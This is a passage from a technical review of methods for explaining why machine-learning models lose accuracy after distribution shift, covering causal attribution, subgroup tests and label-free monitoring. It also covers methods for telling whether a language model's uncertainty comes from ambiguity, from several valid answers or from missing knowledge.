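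$$P_S(v) = \prod_{i \in S} P_{\text{new}}(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\;\prod_{i \notin S} P_{\text{old}}(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

Nobody has data from such a population, so the method reweights the old cases to imitate it. If patients over 80 make up 10% of the old data and 30% of the new, each old patient over 80 counts three times. For a mechanism with causes, the method trains classifiers to tell new cases from old ones and computes the weight

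$$w_i = \frac{P(\text{new} \mid v_i, \mathrm{pa}_i)}{P(\text{old} \mid v_i, \mathrm{pa}_i)} \times \frac{P(\text{old} \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)}{P(\text{new} \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)}$$

The left-hand ratio is high for combinations typical of the new data. The right-hand ratio corrects for causes that have become more common, so a blood pressure typical of old age doesn't get extra weight just because there are more old patients. When several mechanisms change, the method multiplies their weights.

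The method assumes that the graph is correct, that it includes only observed variables, and that mechanisms can change independently. It also assumes that every value in the new data could have occurred in the old data, so it can't handle a wholly unfamiliar kind of input. For example, if none of the old X-rays came from a particular scanner, no weighting of them can imitate that scanner's images.

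### Same loss, different causes

Why should anyone have to supply a graph, when both sets of data are available? Zhang and colleagues answer with an example. A model predicts y as φx, and its loss is the squared error. In one process the input causes the outcome: x has mean μ₁ and variance 1, y equals x plus noise of variance 1, and after deployment the mean of x moves to μ₂. In another process the outcome causes the input: y has mean μ₁ and variance 1, x equals y plus noise, and the mean of y moves to μ₂. In both processes the prediction error is (1 − φ) times the variable that moved, plus noise that stays the same, so the loss rises by

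$$\Delta = (1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2 - \mu_1^2)$$

With φ = 0.5 and a mean that moves from 0 to 2, the loss rises by exactly 1 either way, but the correct explanation differs. If x is a patient's age and y is a measure of frailty, the hospital has started to see older patients. If y is the severity of pneumonia and x is the size of the shadow it causes, the hospital has started to see more severe pneumonia.

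An analyst therefore can't identify the cause from the rise in loss alone. x varies more when y causes it, so an analyst who knew both processes in advance could use this to tell them apart. But Zhang and colleagues point out that, in general, nobody can learn the direction of causation from observational data alone.

The same data can even produce two different attributions. Suppose that x causes y, but an analyst draws the arrow the other way. The old data fit both graphs equally well, because a linear relation with normally distributed noise has an equally simple form in either direction. With the correct graph, the inputs account for the whole rise of 1. With the reversed graph, the outcomes and the relation of inputs to outcomes both appear to have changed, with Shapley values of 1.5 for the outcomes and −0.5 for the relation. These also add up to 1, so the error in the graph can't be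 detected from the total.

The reversed graph needs two changes where the correct one needs only one, which suggests that it is wrong if we expect few changes. Zhang and colleagues also tested a reversed graph, and the method assigned part of the loss to each mechanism even though only the relation between x and y had changed. They argue that such an attribution may still be meaningful, although it is less succinct.

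### How much did each change cause?

Even a correct graph doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose that x causes y and the model predicts y = x. In the old data, x has mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals x plus noise, so the model is as good as it can be. In the new data, the mean of x rises to 2, and y equals 0.5x plus noise. The model's predictions are now off by 0.5x in addition to the noise, so the squared loss rises by the average of (0.5x)², which is 0.25 × (1 + 2²) = 1.25.

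If only the inputs had changed, the loss would not have risen, because the relation the model learned would still have been correct. If only the relation had changed, the loss would have risen by 0.25. How much of the 1.25 rise is attributed to each change therefore depends on which one is counted first.

| Order | Inputs | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change first | 0 | 1.25 |
| Relation changes first | 1.00 | 0.25 |
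| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Most of the loss comes from the two changes combined. Under the new relation, the model's error grows with x, and the new inputs have larger x. Asking for a single cause, or for the percentage each cause contributed, assumes that the two effects are separate.

The three numbers for the inputs measure different things. The 0 is how much the loss would have risen if only the inputs had changed. The 1.00 is how much the loss would fall if someone now restored the old inputs, which is what the removal test from the start of this reference measures. Restoring the old relation would remove all 1.25. The 0.50 is a reasonable way to divide the rise in loss between the two changes, but no single change or repair would alter the loss by that amount. Developers deciding whether to make a repair should therefore estimate how much that repair would reduce the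 loss. Here, the easiest repair would be to retrain the model to predict 0.5x, which would remove the whole 1.25 without reversing either change.

The example also shows why the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Kailash Budhathoki and colleagues, which measures how much each mechanism has changed without considering the model. When the noise has variance 1, the earlier method gives the inputs a score of 2 and the relation a score of 0.625. A developer who read these scores as a ranking of causes would start with the inputs, even though their shift alone would have done no harm.

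### Tests on hospital data

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care from the records of four hospitals in the American Midwest, then tested it on only 250 patients from four hospitals in the South, to imitate a recent deployment. The Brier score rose by 0.0366. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). The method attributed 0.0108 of the increase, or 29.5%, to the change in patients' ages.

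The finding that age mattered was correct, because the researchers had partly created the age difference by leaving some older patients out of the Midwestern data. When they added data from older Midwestern patients and trained a new model, the drop in performance between the regions shrank by 36.6%, and age was no longer an important factor in the remaining drop. The new model also did better than one trained on both regions' data together and one trained only on the 250 Southern patients.

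Acting on the diagnosis and measuring the loss again is a much better test than checking whether the attribution looks sensible. But adding older patients also gave the new model more training data. Adding the same number of younger patients instead would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra data alone.

A study of tumour images from five hospitals has no such check. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each hospital, tested it on the other four, and attributed most of the lost accuracy to differences in the images rather than in how pathologists label them. They note that this fits earlier work in which adapting models to a new hospital's unlabelled images improved accuracy. But the images may differ because of staining, scanners or patients, and each cause would need its own remedy.

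In medical imaging, the labels can change as easily as the images. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that outline brain lesions in scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis. The scans came from four centres, and seven annotators had outlined the lesions. The researchers changed either the annotator or the centre between training and testing, so they knew which change the method should identify as the main cause of a drop in accuracy.

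| What changed | Attributed to annotation | Attributed to scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

The figures are changes in the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap. On average, the method identified the right mechanism in both experiments. But the spread is larger than the average in every cell, so the method could easily identify the wrong mechanism for a particular pair of annotators. Gordaliza and colleagues suspect that some of the change attributed to the other mechanism did come from it, since different annotators may have worked on different kinds of case.

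When the annotator changes, the model's score can fall even if it draws the same outlines as before, because they are now judged by someone with a different opinion, as when radiologists disagree about an X-ray. Gordaliza and colleagues recommend standardising annotation in that case, whereas a new scanner calls for harmonising the images.

### Which patients, and which variables?

An average can hide a large fall in accuracy for a minority of patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, address this with a method called SHIFT, which also works without a detailed causal graph. It starts from a simple split of the change in average loss. If L(a, b) is the average loss when the inputs come from setting a and the relation of outcomes to inputs comes from setting b, then

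$$L(\text{new}, \text{new}) - L(\text{old}, \text{old}) = \big[L(\text{new}, \text{old}) - L(\text{old}, \text{old})\big] + \big[L(\text{new}, \text{new}) - L(\text{new}, \text{old})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of covariate shift, and the second is the effect of outcome shift. This split always changes the inputs first, so in the linear example it would assign 0 to covariate shift and 1.25 to outcome shift.

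SHIFT applies the split within subgroups, in two stages that Singh and colleagues call "where" and "how". Users first choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest fall in accuracy that they care about, for example 5% of patients and 5 percentage points. The "where" stage uses one part of the data to find the subgroup that a shift seems to have harmed most, then uses the rest to test whether the shift lowered accuracy there by more than the chosen amount. The test uses separate data because searching through enough subgroups will turn up one that did badly by chance. SHIFT runs this stage separately for covariate shift and outcome shift.

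If the "where" stage finds a harmed subgroup, the "how" stage tries simpler explanations. For each variable, or group of related variables, SHIFT estimates how accuracy would have changed if the shift had involved only those variables. It then tests whether this accounts for the fall in every subgroup, to within the chosen limit. SHIFT rejects the explanation if it fails this test, and otherwise flags the variables as a possible cause.

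A flag is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear. A positive result in the "where" stage means that the data contradict the claim that nobody was harmed, but in the "how" stage it means only that the data did not contradict an explanation. Several incompatible explanations can pass this test at once. With few patients almost any explanation will pass, so less data produces more flags. Given enough data, the method guarantees that the correct explanation will pass at least 95% of the time if it is among those tested. Singh and colleagues leave it to an expert to determine which flagged variables are responsible.

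In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected an outcome shift in a small subgroup in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for the better of two older tests. For a covariate shift, the figures were 94% and 46%.

Singh and colleagues also studied a model that predicts who has public health insurance, which they trained on census data from Nebraska and applied to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% overall, and by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT flagged demographic variables for both kinds of shift. The researchers then updated the model for the affected subgroup only, with respect to those variables. The AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 when they retrained the model for everyone. The 95% intervals of the two updated models overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better, but it performed at least as well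 and left the model unchanged for people outside the subgroup.

The other case is more convincing. A model for predicting unplanned readmissions lost 6.1% of its accuracy when Singh and colleagues moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly treats people with little or no insurance. In one subgroup, which made up 41.8% of the new patients, it lost 15.4%. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as the leading explanation for both covariate and outcome shift. The researchers reasoned that when a variable is flagged for both, its definition may have changed. They checked how each hospital's data had been extracted and found that the two had counted visits differently.

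After they corrected the extraction, the covariate test no longer found a significant fall in any subgroup. This is close to an ideal test of a diagnosis, because removing the named cause also removed the significant harm from covariate shift. It tests only half of the diagnosis, though, since SHIFT had also flagged the same variable for outcome shift. SHIFT identified only the variable, and people had to work out that the problem was in the counting and not in the patients.

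### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

All of these methods need outcomes from the new setting, which often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that may learn about a loan default only months after making the loan. Until then, developers have the new inputs and the model's predictions, but they can't check whether the predictions are correct.

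*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabeled data without an assumption about the kind of shift. A small example shows why. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have pneumonia, and 180 of these have a shadow on their X-ray. Of the 800 patients without pneumonia, 80 also have a shadow. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" whenever it detects a shadow misses 20 patients who have pneumonia and wrongly diagnoses 80 who don't, so it makes 100 errors, an error rate of 10%.

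Later, half of all X-rays show a shadow. Pneumonia may have become more common but look the same as before. In that case, half of the patients have it, and the error rate is still 10%. Or doctors may have started to send more patients with shadows, whatever the cause, while a shadow is still as good a sign of pneumonia as before. The error rate is then 17%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so a method that is right in one case will be wrong in the other.

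Methods that work well in practice depend on such assumptions, whether or not they are stated. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses old data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model was 90% accurate and 90% of cases scored above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 80% of new cases score above 0.7, the method estimates that accuracy has fallen to 80%. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on tests that included corrupted images and new subpopulations. But it depends on the model becoming less confident when it starts to make mistakes. As *FMMO* (2026) notes, estimates based on confidence also can't explain why performance is falling or which features are responsible.

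Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, try to detect when a deployed model is getting worse and to explain why. They retrain the model many times on random resamples of its training data. They then combine the disagreement among these copies with the copies' typical errors on examples left out of each resample to get a range for each new prediction. A wider range means more uncertainty. Finally, they train a second model to predict this uncertainty from the input features, and use Shapley values to divide the second model's output among the features.

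The model's uncertainty was a fairly good warning of falling accuracy. Mougan and Nielsen compared it with standard statistical tests for a change in the inputs or predictions, on eight datasets and six types of model, and measured how closely each signal followed the model's real errors. Uncertainty followed them most closely for five of the six types, though sometimes by very little (a deviation of 0.58 against 0.61 for gradient boosting, where lower is better). For random forests, one of the standard tests did better, with a deviation of 0.50 against 0.74 for uncertainty, although the paper describes the two as on par.

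The explanation was tested on a model that predicts house prices, with three features shifted by five standard deviations: living area, basement area, and a column of random numbers unrelated to price. The statistical tests flagged all three. The Shapley values highlighted the two areas and gave little weight to the random numbers. This is useful because a developer could otherwise waste days investigating a change that does no harm.

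However, the experiment doesn't establish that the two areas caused any errors. There are no true prices to compare with the predictions, because nobody knows what a house would sell for if its living area were five standard deviations larger. Mougan and Nielsen avoided artificial shifts in their main comparison for this reason. The explanation also describes a second model's estimate of the first model's uncertainty rather than its errors. Mougan and Nielsen claim only that it offers a "plausible cause".

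In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) attribute an estimated loss directly to parts of the input. Suppose that specks of dirt have settled on a camera lens. Their method uses optimal transport to match new images to old ones in a way that minimizes the total difference between matched images. It then replaces parts of each new image with the same parts of its match and computes how the estimated loss changes. The result might show that the specks matter only in one corner. Decker and colleagues note that retraining would not fix a defective sensor, so locating the problem can save developers the expense of retraining the model needlessly.

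The matching assumes that the shift changed how things look but not the outcomes. That is reasonable if the lens is dirty, but not if the camera now films different things. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes the assumption by letting the outcomes and some of the inputs change together, but it still rules out other kinds of shift.

A more modest option is to explain only the change in predictions, which doesn't require outcomes. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in a model's average prediction to changes in the size of subgroups, such as the share of loan applicants who have a job. Between two periods in a breast cancer dataset, the average predicted probability of malignancy fell by 0.253, and an increase in one type of case accounted for most of the fall. But a fall in predicted malignancy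 may be correct, so this method can't replace an explanation of errors.

It may be better to obtain a few outcomes than to rely on an assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's own predictions in place of the missing outcomes, then corrects the bias with a small number of real ones. Versions that use no real outcomes have guarantees against false alarms only if the model is calibrated, which is doubtful after a shift. The method raises an alarm without identifying the cause, but the outcomes it collects could also be used to look for one.

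### A changed population or a broken pipeline

People still do most of the work of finding the cause. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that detecting problems is largely automatic but investigating them is not. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use.

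Leest and colleagues focus on whether the population has changed or only the records of it. They use data from a music-streaming service and a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the software that assembles the data may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros. Those users are no more likely to leave than before. The first problem may call for retraining the model, and the second for fixing the software.

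The researchers simulated both problems and estimated the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) without using new outcomes. One estimate reweighted the old cases, which assumes the population changed. Another used optimal transport, which assumes only the records changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What really changed | Assuming the score is unchanged | Assuming a new population | Assuming new records only |
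|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimate was good when its assumption held. Otherwise, it was worse than assuming that nothing had happened to the model at all.

To find out which assumption holds, Leest and colleagues look outside the features, at the logs that data software already keeps. These record, for example, whether the matching succeeded for each user and how old the listening data were. Their method recreates the logged faults in old data whose outcomes are known, by blanking out the same share of records or substituting older ones. It then reweights the old cases to match the new population, using only features that the faults didn't affect. Running the model on the result gives an estimate of its current performance. Running it again with one fault left out gives an estimate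 of what repairing that fault would gain:

$$\text{gain}_j = V(\text{new population, all faults except } j) - V(\text{new population, all faults})$$

where V is the model's performance. This is the removal test again, carried out on a reconstruction. Unlike a Shapley value, it estimates what a particular repair would achieve.

The combined method usually estimated current performance more accurately than methods that assumed one kind of change. When the researchers removed some of the streaming data, for instance, its average error in estimating the F1 score was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone. Reweighting also made estimates of the gain from a repair more accurate in every combination of dataset, fault and performance measure.

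In a simulation of twelve weeks of monitoring with five faults, the largest fault was not always the one worth repairing. In week 6, user profile matching was failing for a substantial share of users, but fixing it would have helped little, and a changed table of payment types mattered more. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have missed more of the subscribers who were about to leave.

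The researchers introduced all of these faults themselves and, in most of the experiments, gave the method a correct list of them. Real faults may leave no trace in the logs, and some falls in performance may have nothing to do with the software. In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply, and the method missed it. The fall also occurred without the added faults, in a week when the share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues could not establish why. If similar users had become more likely to leave, that would be an outcome shift, and reweighting old cases by their inputs could not have reproduced it.

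## Why is a language model unsure of a particular answer?

A hospital can compare this year's records with last year's, but someone who asks a language model a single question has to ask again to get another answer to compare with the first. Language models usually draw each answer at random from the probabilities they compute, so repeating a question may produce different answers. Researchers have tried to work out why a model is uncertain from how these answers differ, or from how they change when the question changes.

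Most of this research distinguishes the three causes that Goloburda and colleagues chose for their study, each of which calls for its own response.

| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Asking which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, if the model hasn't learned it | Look it up, or decline to answer |
| Ambiguous question | Asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, when there are two films | Ask which film |
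| Several valid answers | Asking for an animal that lives in the desert | Give any of them |

Some papers use "ambiguity" both for unclear questions and for clear questions with several valid answers, and the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tends to merge them. The two cases need different responses. If a user asks for the name of a desert animal, a system that asks which one they mean has misunderstood the request. If a question could refer to several films, a system that picks one at random may answer about the wrong film.

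### One question in three versions

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues tested how each cause affects the usual measures of uncertainty. They built 539 triplets of matched questions from questions that each had a list of valid answers, such as the two main factions in the English Civil War. GPT-5 wrote one version of each question in which only one answer from the list was correct, and another in which any of them was. It made the third, ambiguous version by removing a key detail from the single-answer version. In an example from the prompt, a question about the first club to win three named football tournaments became a question about "all three of those tournaments". Human annotators checked every question and had to edit 218 of the 592 ambiguous drafts, but only 48 of the drafts with several valid answers.

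Five models answered the questions, and 16 methods scored the uncertainty of each answer. The researchers compared the methods by their prediction rejection ratio:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Here A is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share the system withholds, starting with the most uncertain. A method scores 1 if it ranks every wrong answer as more uncertain than every correct one, and about 0 if it ranks them at random.

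The table shows results for four of the methods, averaged over the five models. Sequence probability is the probability of the answer's exact wording. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies close in meaning to the model's main answer. For stated confidence, the model receives its own answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

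| Method | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when missing knowledge was no longer the only cause of uncertainty. Semantic density and stated confidence were the best methods for questions with one valid answer, but their performance dropped the most when several answers were valid. A developer who chose a method by its results on ordinary quiz questions could therefore pick one of the least robust.

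### Why knowledge can look like ignorance

If a model knows N valid answers and considers them equally likely, each has a probability of 1/N, so the uncertainty is −log(1/N) = log N. When asked to name a desert animal, a model that knows eight has 3 bits of uncertainty, and a model that knows only one has zero. A model that knows nothing about deserts and guesses among eight animals also has 3 bits, so the measure doesn't distinguish knowing many answers from knowing none. Measures based on agreement have the same problem, because a model that knows many animals will name different ones when someone repeats the question.

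There were some exceptions for the smallest Llama and Qwen models, where 4 and 7 of the 16 methods, respectively, did slightly better when several answers were valid. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that these models may know only one of the answers and repeat it. The methods did much worse on the larger Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters. Its score for semantic density fell from 0.814 to 0.320, and for stated confidence from 0.764 to 0.076.

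The models tended to settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. They almost never asked what the question meant. The smallest Llama model did so for 19 of the 539 ambiguous questions, Qwen for 4, and the other three models for none. But the prompt told them to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer", which discourages asking. The low uncertainty is more informative than these counts, because a model that has to guess at a reading could still guess a different one each time.

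The evidence that ambiguity makes the scores less useful is somewhat weaker than it looks in the table. Goloburda and colleagues count every direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, so adding these questions raises GPT-4.1's error rate from 5% to 53%, which makes the two settings hard to compare. For GPT-4.1, sequence probability had about the same AUROC with the ambiguous questions (0.729) as without them (0.722), though the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.921 to 0.662 when they were added. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ambiguous questions lowered every method's AUROC less than questions with several valid answers did.

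An appendix repeats the comparison for two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The researchers couldn't see the probabilities of these models' words, so they could use only five methods. All five did worse when the researchers added other causes of uncertainty. When several answers were valid, the score for measuring agreement among repeated answers fell from 0.690 to 0.269 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.623 to 0.180 for GPT-5.6. Counting the distinct meanings among GPT-5.6's answers scored −0.029, slightly worse than ranking at random. On the mixture of all three kinds of question, stated confidence did best, scoring 0.542 for GPT-5.4 and 0.422 for GPT-5.6. No other method scored above 0.385 for GPT-5.4 or 0.277 for GPT-5.6.

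### A limit on what the probabilities can show

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no formula can solve the problem of several valid answers if it uses only the model's probabilities for those answers. If p* stands for the true probabilities and p for the model's, the total uncertainty is

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{several valid answers}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{missing knowledge}}$$

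When only one answer is correct, the first term is zero and the second is −log p(correct answer). High entropy is then a useful warning, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't have assigned much of it to the correct answer.

This no longer holds when there are several valid answers. For any prediction over K answers, the second term is zero if the true probabilities match the prediction, because the model has nothing left to learn. But if the only correct answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, the second term is at least log K, because that probability is at most 1/K. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no calculation based on it alone can distinguish them. For example, a model that divides its probability equally among four diabetes drugs may have learned that doctors prescribe all four equally often, or it may have learned nothing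 about which of them is right.

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true probability of each answer by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions it together with the question's key terms. When the question asked for a component of the "fire triangle", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They checked how well each measure ranked questions by missing knowledge, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For one 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on questions with a single answer and 0.55 on questions with several. The score for disagreement in an ensemble of three different models fell from 0.85 to 0.51.

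The near-chance results probably overstate the practical problem. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, but it counts as lacking much knowledge because it gives no probability to heat or fuel. Goloburda and colleagues accept any valid answer as correct, which is closer to what a user wants. In their study, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.80 to 0.74 for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3. The equivalent measure for the same version fell from 0.76 to 0.53 in the study by Tomov and colleagues.

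The proof covers only methods that work from a single set of answer probabilities. A diagnosis therefore needs other evidence, such as how the model answers a changed question or the reasons it gives with each answer.

### Rewriting the question

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), Hou, Liu and colleagues generate several clarifications of a question, add each one to the question in turn, and compare the answers. If p_k is the model's prediction with clarification k, and p̄ is the average over K clarifications, then

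$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{mostly missing knowledge}}$$

This is the formula for splitting the entropy of an ensemble, but with the labels of its two terms swapped. The model stays the same and the question varies, so disagreement among the answers is a sign of ambiguity rather than missing knowledge. The method is also a small intervention, because it removes the suspected ambiguity and measures how much uncertainty remains.

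The example of the snake in *The Jungle Book* comes from Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?* Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. Suppose that each clarification names one of the films, and that the model considers only these two actors. The split then depends on what the model knows (in bits):

| Films the model knows | Answer for 1967 | Answer for 2016 | Total | Ambiguity | Missing knowledge |
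|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Holloway | Johansson | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Only 1967 | Holloway | 0.5 each | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The wording is equally ambiguous in every row, but the estimated ambiguity falls from 1 bit to zero as the model's knowledge decreases. That may be reasonable, since clarifying which film the user means doesn't help a model that can't answer for either.

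Questions with several valid answers are a more serious problem. A request for a desert animal needs no clarification, so the ambiguity term is zero. If a model knows eight such animals and is equally likely to name each, the method would assign it 3 bits of "missing knowledge", although it lacks no relevant knowledge. Hou and colleagues interpret the remaining entropy as missing knowledge by assuming that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, but here the range of valid answers is another source.

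### Ambiguous for which model?

Tang and colleagues separate the ambiguity of a question from the ambiguity that a particular model can act on, which depends on how many of the valid answers the model knows. If the model knows none, it should decline to answer; if it knows one, it should give that answer; and if it knows several, it should ask the user to clarify.

CircleClar asks the model several times to list every plausible answer to the question. For each answer on the combined list, the model writes a clarified question for which only that answer would be correct, then answers the clarified question several times. For "Scarlett Johansson", the clarified question might name the 2016 film. CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model gives it more often than any other answer and above a set frequency. This removes many invalid answers, but a false answer can remain if the model gives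 it consistently.

In seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, CircleClar was more accurate than the alternatives at recovering the valid answers that a model knows. Its advantage depends on the model. On 1,000 ambiguous questions, Qwen3-30B had an F1 score of 24.5 when it listed the answers once and 46.3 with CircleClar. GPT-5.5 gained very little from the extra steps, which raised its score from 46.9 to 49.3.

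Tang and colleagues also tested how well four earlier ambiguity detectors, including one based on clarification ensembling, could detect whether a model knew at least two valid answers. Most did little better than chance. The comparison is slightly unfair because most of those detectors measure ambiguity in the question itself. The reference labels also resemble CircleClar's own procedure, since a model counted as knowing an answer if it could reliably give it in response to a clarified question from the dataset.

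The rule for choosing a response can also fail when a model can identify a possible reading of a question but can't answer it. For example, a model may be able to identify two *Jungle Book* films but name the voice actor in only one. Under this rule, it should answer without asking which film the user means, even though the user may mean the other one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out such readings.

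### Looking for clues in ten answers

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) leave the question unchanged and look at the content of the answers. They asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Arthur Meighen and mentioned his taking office in July, while others named Robert Borden and mentioned his serving until July. The model evidently had the relevant facts, so the problem was that "in 1920" didn't specify a date.

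Another question was about the sequence of energy changes in a battery-powered flashlight. Five of the ten answers began with electrical energy and the other five with chemical energy. Here, the disagreement pointed to a missing fact, that a battery stores chemical energy.

To automate this kind of analysis, Nan and colleagues collect ten answers to each question and continue only if their entropy is above 0.89 bits. With two distinct answers, a 7–3 split falls just below this threshold and a 6–4 split is above it. They then give the question and all ten answers to a second model, usually o1-mini. The prompt attributes the answers to a person called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own. The second model classifies the problem as an unclear question, a lack of knowledge on Tom's part, or both. If Tom lacks knowledge, the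 researchers use a further prompt to request one precise concept that would resolve the disagreement.

This diagnosis is more specific than "missing knowledge", and someone can test it by supplying the concept. But the list of causes doesn't include questions with several valid answers, so the second model would misdiagnose a request to name a desert animal.

The method also misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, but the correct answer was *The Kentuckian*. Ten identical answers have zero entropy, so the method would never pass them to the second model. The method would probably also miss many ambiguous questions, because the models in the triplet study often settled on one reading.

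### Removing the named cause

Nan and colleagues tested their diagnoses by intervention. They first had a model clarify the uncertain questions, whatever their label, and collected ten new answers to each. If the labels are right, clarification should reduce uncertainty much more for questions labelled ambiguous than for those labelled as missing knowledge. The table shows the average reduction.

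| Model and questions | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AmbigQA | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| GPT-3.5, AmbigQA | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenBookQA | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-3.5, OpenBookQA | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is right in every row, and it was also right when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers, though the three labels were closer together on AmbigQA. So the labels contain some information about the cause, but they don't separate the causes cleanly. Nan and colleagues write in their introduction that clarification has little effect when knowledge is missing, but on OpenBookQA clarification removed about half of Llama's uncertainty in such cases.

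One possible reason is that the clarifications supplied knowledge. The prompt asked for conditions or explanations based on real-world facts, which could give away part of an answer. Another is that the researchers chose questions whose first ten answers disagreed strongly. Some of that disagreement was due to chance, so ten new answers would probably disagree less even with the same wording. Asking the original questions again would have shown how much of the reduction came from this effect, but the paper reports no such control. The differences between the labels are therefore better evidence than the size of any one reduction.

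In the other test, Nan and colleagues took physics and chemistry questions that the model was unsure about from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They searched the web for the concept named as missing and put the resulting passage before the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on the physics questions rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, and its uncertainty fell by almost half.

That is a very large improvement, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis caused it. The researchers report no control in which the model received a passage found without a diagnosis, for example by using the question itself as the search query. Such a passage might have helped just as much. It would also have been useful to give the model a passage about a concept that the method had named for a different physics question. If that passage also helped, the improvement would have come from extra physics in general.

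An appendix offers a partial comparison. Instead of searching the web, o1-mini wrote an explanation of the named concept.

| Model and subject | Accuracy with a web passage | Accuracy with a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, physics | 29.6% → 72.2% | 35.7% → 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, chemistry | 37.0% → 74.1% | 34.9% → 35.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, physics | 28.3% → 34.8% | 28.3% → 35.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, chemistry | 30.8% → 35.9% | 30.7% → 34.6% |

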